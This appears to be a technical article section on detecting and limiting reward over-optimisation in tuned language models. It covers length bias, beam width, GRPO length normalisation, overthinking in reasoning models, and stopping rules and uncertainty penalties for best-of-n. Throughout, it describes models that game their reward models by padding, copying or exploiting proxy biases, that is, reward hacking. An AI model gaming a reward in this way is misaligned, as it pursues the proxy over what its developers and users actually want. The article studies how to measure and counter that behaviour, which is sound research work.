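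Length-controlled win rates do not fully correct for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model trained to obey length limits. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. A difference of a few points in this win rate between two beam widths could therefore still come from length.

A more serious problem for beam search is that the regression cannot separate harm caused by length from harm that only accompanies it. For example, if a fifth of the summaries from a wide beam are very long copies of the post that win 10% of comparisons, and the rest are of normal length and win 60%, the overall win rate is 50%. Because the long summaries lose more often, the regression would estimate a large negative φ and a length-controlled win rate of about 60%. The adjustment would remove the entire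 loss even if the judge penalised only the copying, so it would not prove that length was the cause.

Dubois and colleagues noticed a related loophole. A developer could truncate the answers to instructions that a model handles badly, so that the correction attributes their poor quality to short length. They limit this by penalising large values of φ when they fit the regression. The penalty reduces the problem, but only changing the outputs themselves can establish whether length accounts for the poor quality.

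### Comparing beam widths at equal length

Nobody appears to have published such a test for beam search on preference-tuned models. It would need little more than the existing summaries and a judge.

The simplest test would be to cut each 20-beam summary after the last full sentence that fits within the length of the five-beam summary of the same post, then measure both win rates again. In the syringe example, this would remove the copied passage. If most of the lost quality returned across all 256 posts, the added text would be at fault. If it did not, the wide beam must also have made the opening sentences worse, as the common-cause claim predicts. Cutting can damage a summary whose main point comes at the end, so researchers should also cut some ordinary summaries the same way as a control.

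Researchers could test whether the added text does harm through its length or its content by padding good five-beam summaries. They could add a copied passage to one set and an equally long, accurate and relevant passage to another. If both win rates fell by a similar amount, that would support the claim that length alone accounts for the loss of quality. A fall only in the set with the copied passage would point to copying as the cause.

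Neither edit shows what would happen if the beam were widened but the outputs could not get longer. To test this, the researchers could restrict the decoder to summaries of, say, 30 to 48 tokens at every beam width and record the implicit reward of each. If the reward rose with beam width while the win rate fell, the search would be over-optimising even without an increase in length, as in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. If the win rate held steady, the original decline would depend on the decoder being able to produce longer summaries.

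Comparing only posts whose summaries happen to have the same length at both widths would be easier, but it would understate the harm. Those are likely to be the posts on which the wide beam did not go wrong, like the wheelchair post.

The tests would also need more posts than the 256 in the original experiment. If comparisons are independent and win rates are near 50%, a test needs about 1,600 posts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. Using the same posts in every condition would lower that number, but 256 would be enough to detect only a large effect.

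## Telling over-optimised length from useful length

Editing outputs and decoding at fixed lengths take effort, and developers usually notice a rise in average length first. They can use that rise as a test for over-optimisation. The test is sensitive if most over-optimised models show the rise, and specific if most other models do not.

### The same rise in two tasks

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose that 30 of every 100 tuned models are over-optimised, and that a model tests positive if its outputs have become at least 50% longer. Among 100 summarisers, 24 of the 30 over-optimised models test positive. So do 7 of the other 70, because a good summary rarely needs to be longer. Over-optimised models account for 24 of the 31 positive results, or 77%.

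If the 100 models instead solve mathematical problems by writing out their reasoning, 24 of the 30 over-optimised models still test positive, but so do 49 of the other 70, because longer reasoning often helps. Only 24 of the 73 positive results, or 33%, then come from over-optimised models, which is barely above the 30% of all the models that are over-optimised.

| Task | Positive if over-optimised | Positive if not | Chance of over-optimisation after a positive result | After a negative result |
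|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 80% | 70% | 33% | 22% |
| Summarisation with a length cap | 10% | 5% | 46% | 29% |

With a length cap, few summarisers of either kind can grow. A negative result then leaves the chance of over-optimisation almost unchanged.

The sensitivity of length growth as a sign of over-optimisation depends on whether the reward favours longer outputs and whether outputs have room to grow. It also depends on the statistic used, since a few extremely long outputs barely change the median. Specificity is highest in tasks where good outputs have a fairly fixed length. Developers can improve specificity by counting only growth that exceeds the reference model's growth under the same decoder.

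### Longer reasoning that raises accuracy

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer, are the main case in which length growth wrongly suggests over-optimisation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GRPO. Its rule-based reward depended only on a correct final answer and the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the average response grew steadily longer. Late in training, the researchers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The old limit had probably been cutting off useful reasoning.

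A rule that checks answers against known solutions is a close proxy for the gold reward, so it has few errors for heavy optimisation to exploit. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for tasks with known solutions because they had seen large-scale training exploit such models. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also describes performance and length rising together in a 32-billion-parameter model.

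Extra tokens help only if they contain useful work. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding length directly made responses much longer but left accuracy about the same.

### Length that comes from averaging the loss

Some of the growth in reasoning length may come from a detail of the training formula, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. For each group of sampled answers, GRPO maximises, in simplified form,

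average over answers i of (1/|yᵢ|) × Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

The reward Rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. ρᵢₜ is the ratio of token t's new probability to its old one. The problem comes from the factor 1/|yᵢ|, which averages over the tokens of each answer.

Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so Aᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Dividing Aᵢ by the answer's length gives each token a weight of −0.005 in a 200-token wrong answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Training discourages the long wrong answer a fifth as strongly per token, so wrong answers tend to grow. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

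Liu and colleagues divided by a constant instead of by length. They also removed the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each formula. At first, length rose with reward in both cases. Once reward gains slowed, answers kept getting longer only under the original formula. On five benchmarks, the corrected formula made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same.

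The problem extends beyond GRPO. All five open-source implementations of PPO that Liu and colleagues checked also divided by answer length, although the PPO formula does not. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias in a related training method, where training on both wrong and correct answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

It is unclear how much this contributed to the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output length. Guo and colleagues' published objective uses the probabilities of whole answers and does not divide by length, but their software may have worked differently.

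This kind of growth comes from the averaging rather than from over-optimisation, since the reward is accurate. Developers can look for it by plotting the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately during training, using the same questions throughout. The change over time matters more than the difference between the two, because wrong answers are often longer anyway. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones on hard benchmarks.

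### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

A finished reasoning model can also do worse when it reasons for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks where this happens. In one, the model must say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, despite irrelevant probabilities surrounding the question. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer.

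The researchers also ranked five answers to each question by length. With five distractors, about 70% of DeepSeek-R1's shortest answers were correct, compared with about 30% of its longest. Accuracy did not fall this way when they varied length through the prompt, so the longest answers may have been long because the model had already made a mistake. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

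Other researchers interrupt the reasoning at many points and ask for an immediate answer. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this with six models. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had first peaked, and final accuracy was 9 points below the peak. Yet more excess reasoning did not mean a bigger loss:

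| Benchmark | Reasoning tokens after the peak | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.8 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 61.4% | 17.0 |

These losses are probably overestimated, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. Guan and colleagues estimated accuracy at each point from 16 answers. If true accuracy stayed at 50% across 32 points, the highest estimate would average about 75%, and the model would appear to lose 25 percentage points. The error is smaller when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, which may partly explain the low figure for MATH-500.

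Zhou, Rong and Lin avoided this problem in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (November 2026). Without looking at how the reasoning ended, they found 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the correct answer. They then let the model continue four times from each point. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

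Zhou and colleagues also explain why accuracy often appears to fall with length. Many graphs show accuracy only among chains of reasoning that are still running. Chains on easy problems finish early, so the remaining ones increasingly come from hard problems. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the model's unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points. Accuracy improved by 8.5 points among the chains that continued, but the change in which chains remained lowered the overall figure by 16.8. The same pattern appeared in all eleven settings they tested, though in one the improvement was within the margin of error.

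Errors in reasoning need not come from the reward. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses models trained only on worked examples. In its theory, errors can accumulate or be amplified when such a model's reasoning runs longer than its training examples.

### Short outputs that hide other faults

A length penalty or cap can hide over-optimisation by keeping length steady while other faults grow. Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised summaries stayed below 48 tokens, and a length penalty can lead optimisation to exploit another bias in the reward model instead.

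DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, provides an example from a much larger model. For its helpfulness reward, Guo and colleagues collected 66,000 preference pairs in which preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall. Even with lengths balanced, they found that long training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, so they used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

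Stopping a model's reasoning early can also shorten its output without preventing wrong answers. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, in which a model keeps its correct answer but continues to write, from harmful overthinking, in which it ends with a wrong one. In models that reason about images, early stopping reduced verbose overthinking by up to 50% but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

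Caps also distort the average length. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 44% of the chains reached a cap of 4,096 tokens, compared with 11% for a cap of 16,384. Developers who use a cap should therefore report how many outputs reach it.

### What to measure beside length

Four other measures cover most of what length misses:

| Measure | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Quality on held-out prompts | Whether the outputs have become worse | A judge that favours long answers can hide a decline |
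| Copying and repetition rates | What the extra text consists of | Fluent padding goes unnoticed |
| Tokens per correct answer | Whether extra reasoning is worth its cost | It can improve while accuracy falls |
| Gap between proxy and independent scores | Whether selection is exploiting the proxy | Both scores may share the same bias |

The last measure comes closest to the definition of over-optimisation. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) lists "reward up, eval down" as a warning sign and recommends checking each component of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour. In one of the book's training runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The two scores usually have different units, so developers can divide each by its standard deviation on the reference model's outputs before comparing them.

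Tokens per correct answer is the average number of tokens divided by accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested several stopping rules on saved chains from their 1.5-billion-parameter model, and their results give these values:

| Rule | Accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to the end | 77.3% | 2,808 | 3,633 |
| Stop when answers agree | 65.5% | 1,625 | 2,481 |
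| Vote among answers from different points | 71.8% | 3,087 | 4,299 |
| Stop at the best point, knowing the solution | 79.1% | 1,713 | 2,166 |

Stopping when answers agree saves 1,183 tokens per question but lowers accuracy by 11.8 points. Reasoning to the end therefore takes about 10,000 more tokens for each additional correct answer. *s1* (2025) compares such trade-offs using the average slope of accuracy against reasoning tokens. Here the slope is about one point per 100 tokens, which many users would consider worthwhile.

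Even knowing exactly when to stop would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points. For these models, stopping early mainly saves compute.

### Narrowing the beam

If the companion measures point to over-optimisation, developers using beam search can narrow the beam without retraining the model. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the best width was five for the DPO summarisers and two for the PPO one, so developers need to choose the width separately for each model, using an independent score on held-out prompts.

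The drawback is that the same beam width applies to every prompt. If only a few summaries grow far too long, as the three printed examples suggest, a narrower beam may lose improvements in the others. Developers could instead decode at two widths and keep the narrow-beam summary whenever the wide-beam one contains a long copied passage. Nobody appears to have tested this on preference-tuned summarisers.

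### Stopping when the scores look dangerous

For best-of-n, Yano and colleagues propose a rule that sets a separate stopping point for each prompt. After at least 32 candidates, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to their reward scores. It treats the distribution with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones, so it doesn't require known solutions. If the wrong answers have the larger spread, the rule estimates the turning point with the tail-competition formula and stops sampling once the number of candidates reaches it.

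The turning point can differ greatly between reward models. The researchers' average scores and spreads for one set of answers to school mathematics problems imply a turning point of about 22 candidates with a reward model called RAMO and about 280 with a small Skywork model. These figures are rough because they pool different problems.

The researchers tested the rule on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The table gives accuracy with a budget of 8,192 candidates. The "harmed cases" are those in which they identified reward hacking.

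| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, with stopping | Harmed cases, no stopping | Harmed cases, with stopping | Sampling saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork, 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Skywork, 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

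Stopping reduced sampling by between a fifth and a third with almost no effect on overall accuracy, but it recovered only part of the loss in the harmed cases. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy in those cases was 15.8% at 32 candidates, twice what the stopping rule achieved at the full budget.

The rule also depends on correct answers having a higher average score than wrong ones, and the researchers have not extended it to open-ended tasks. Summaries often cannot be classed as simply correct or wrong, and the candidates in a beam search are not independent samples.

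### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic best-of-n lowers the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar, on the assumption that the reward model is least reliable there. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts familiar answers well and unusual ones poorly, so its squared error serves as a measure of uncertainty, u(x, y). Selection then uses

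r(x, y) − λ × u(x, y)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers sampled up to 512 answers from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by accuracy at n = 512:

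| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward worked better than combining it with the penalty. In a separate GSM8K test at n = 512, accuracy was 72.5% with a penalty strength of λ = 0.2 and 81.0% with λ = 0.8.

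In one example, the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step answer with the wrong result first among 1,000 candidates, while the penalised score ranked it 996th. The answer was also not in the required format, so some of the improvement may come from choosing correctly formatted answers. Yu and colleagues do not report how the average length of the selected answers changed.

Because the penalty depends on unfamiliarity rather than length, it could also penalise unusual short answers that a length penalty would favour, but it could reject an unusually good answer too. For beam search on summarisers, a useful first check would be whether a copied post gets a higher uncertainty score than an ordinary summary.
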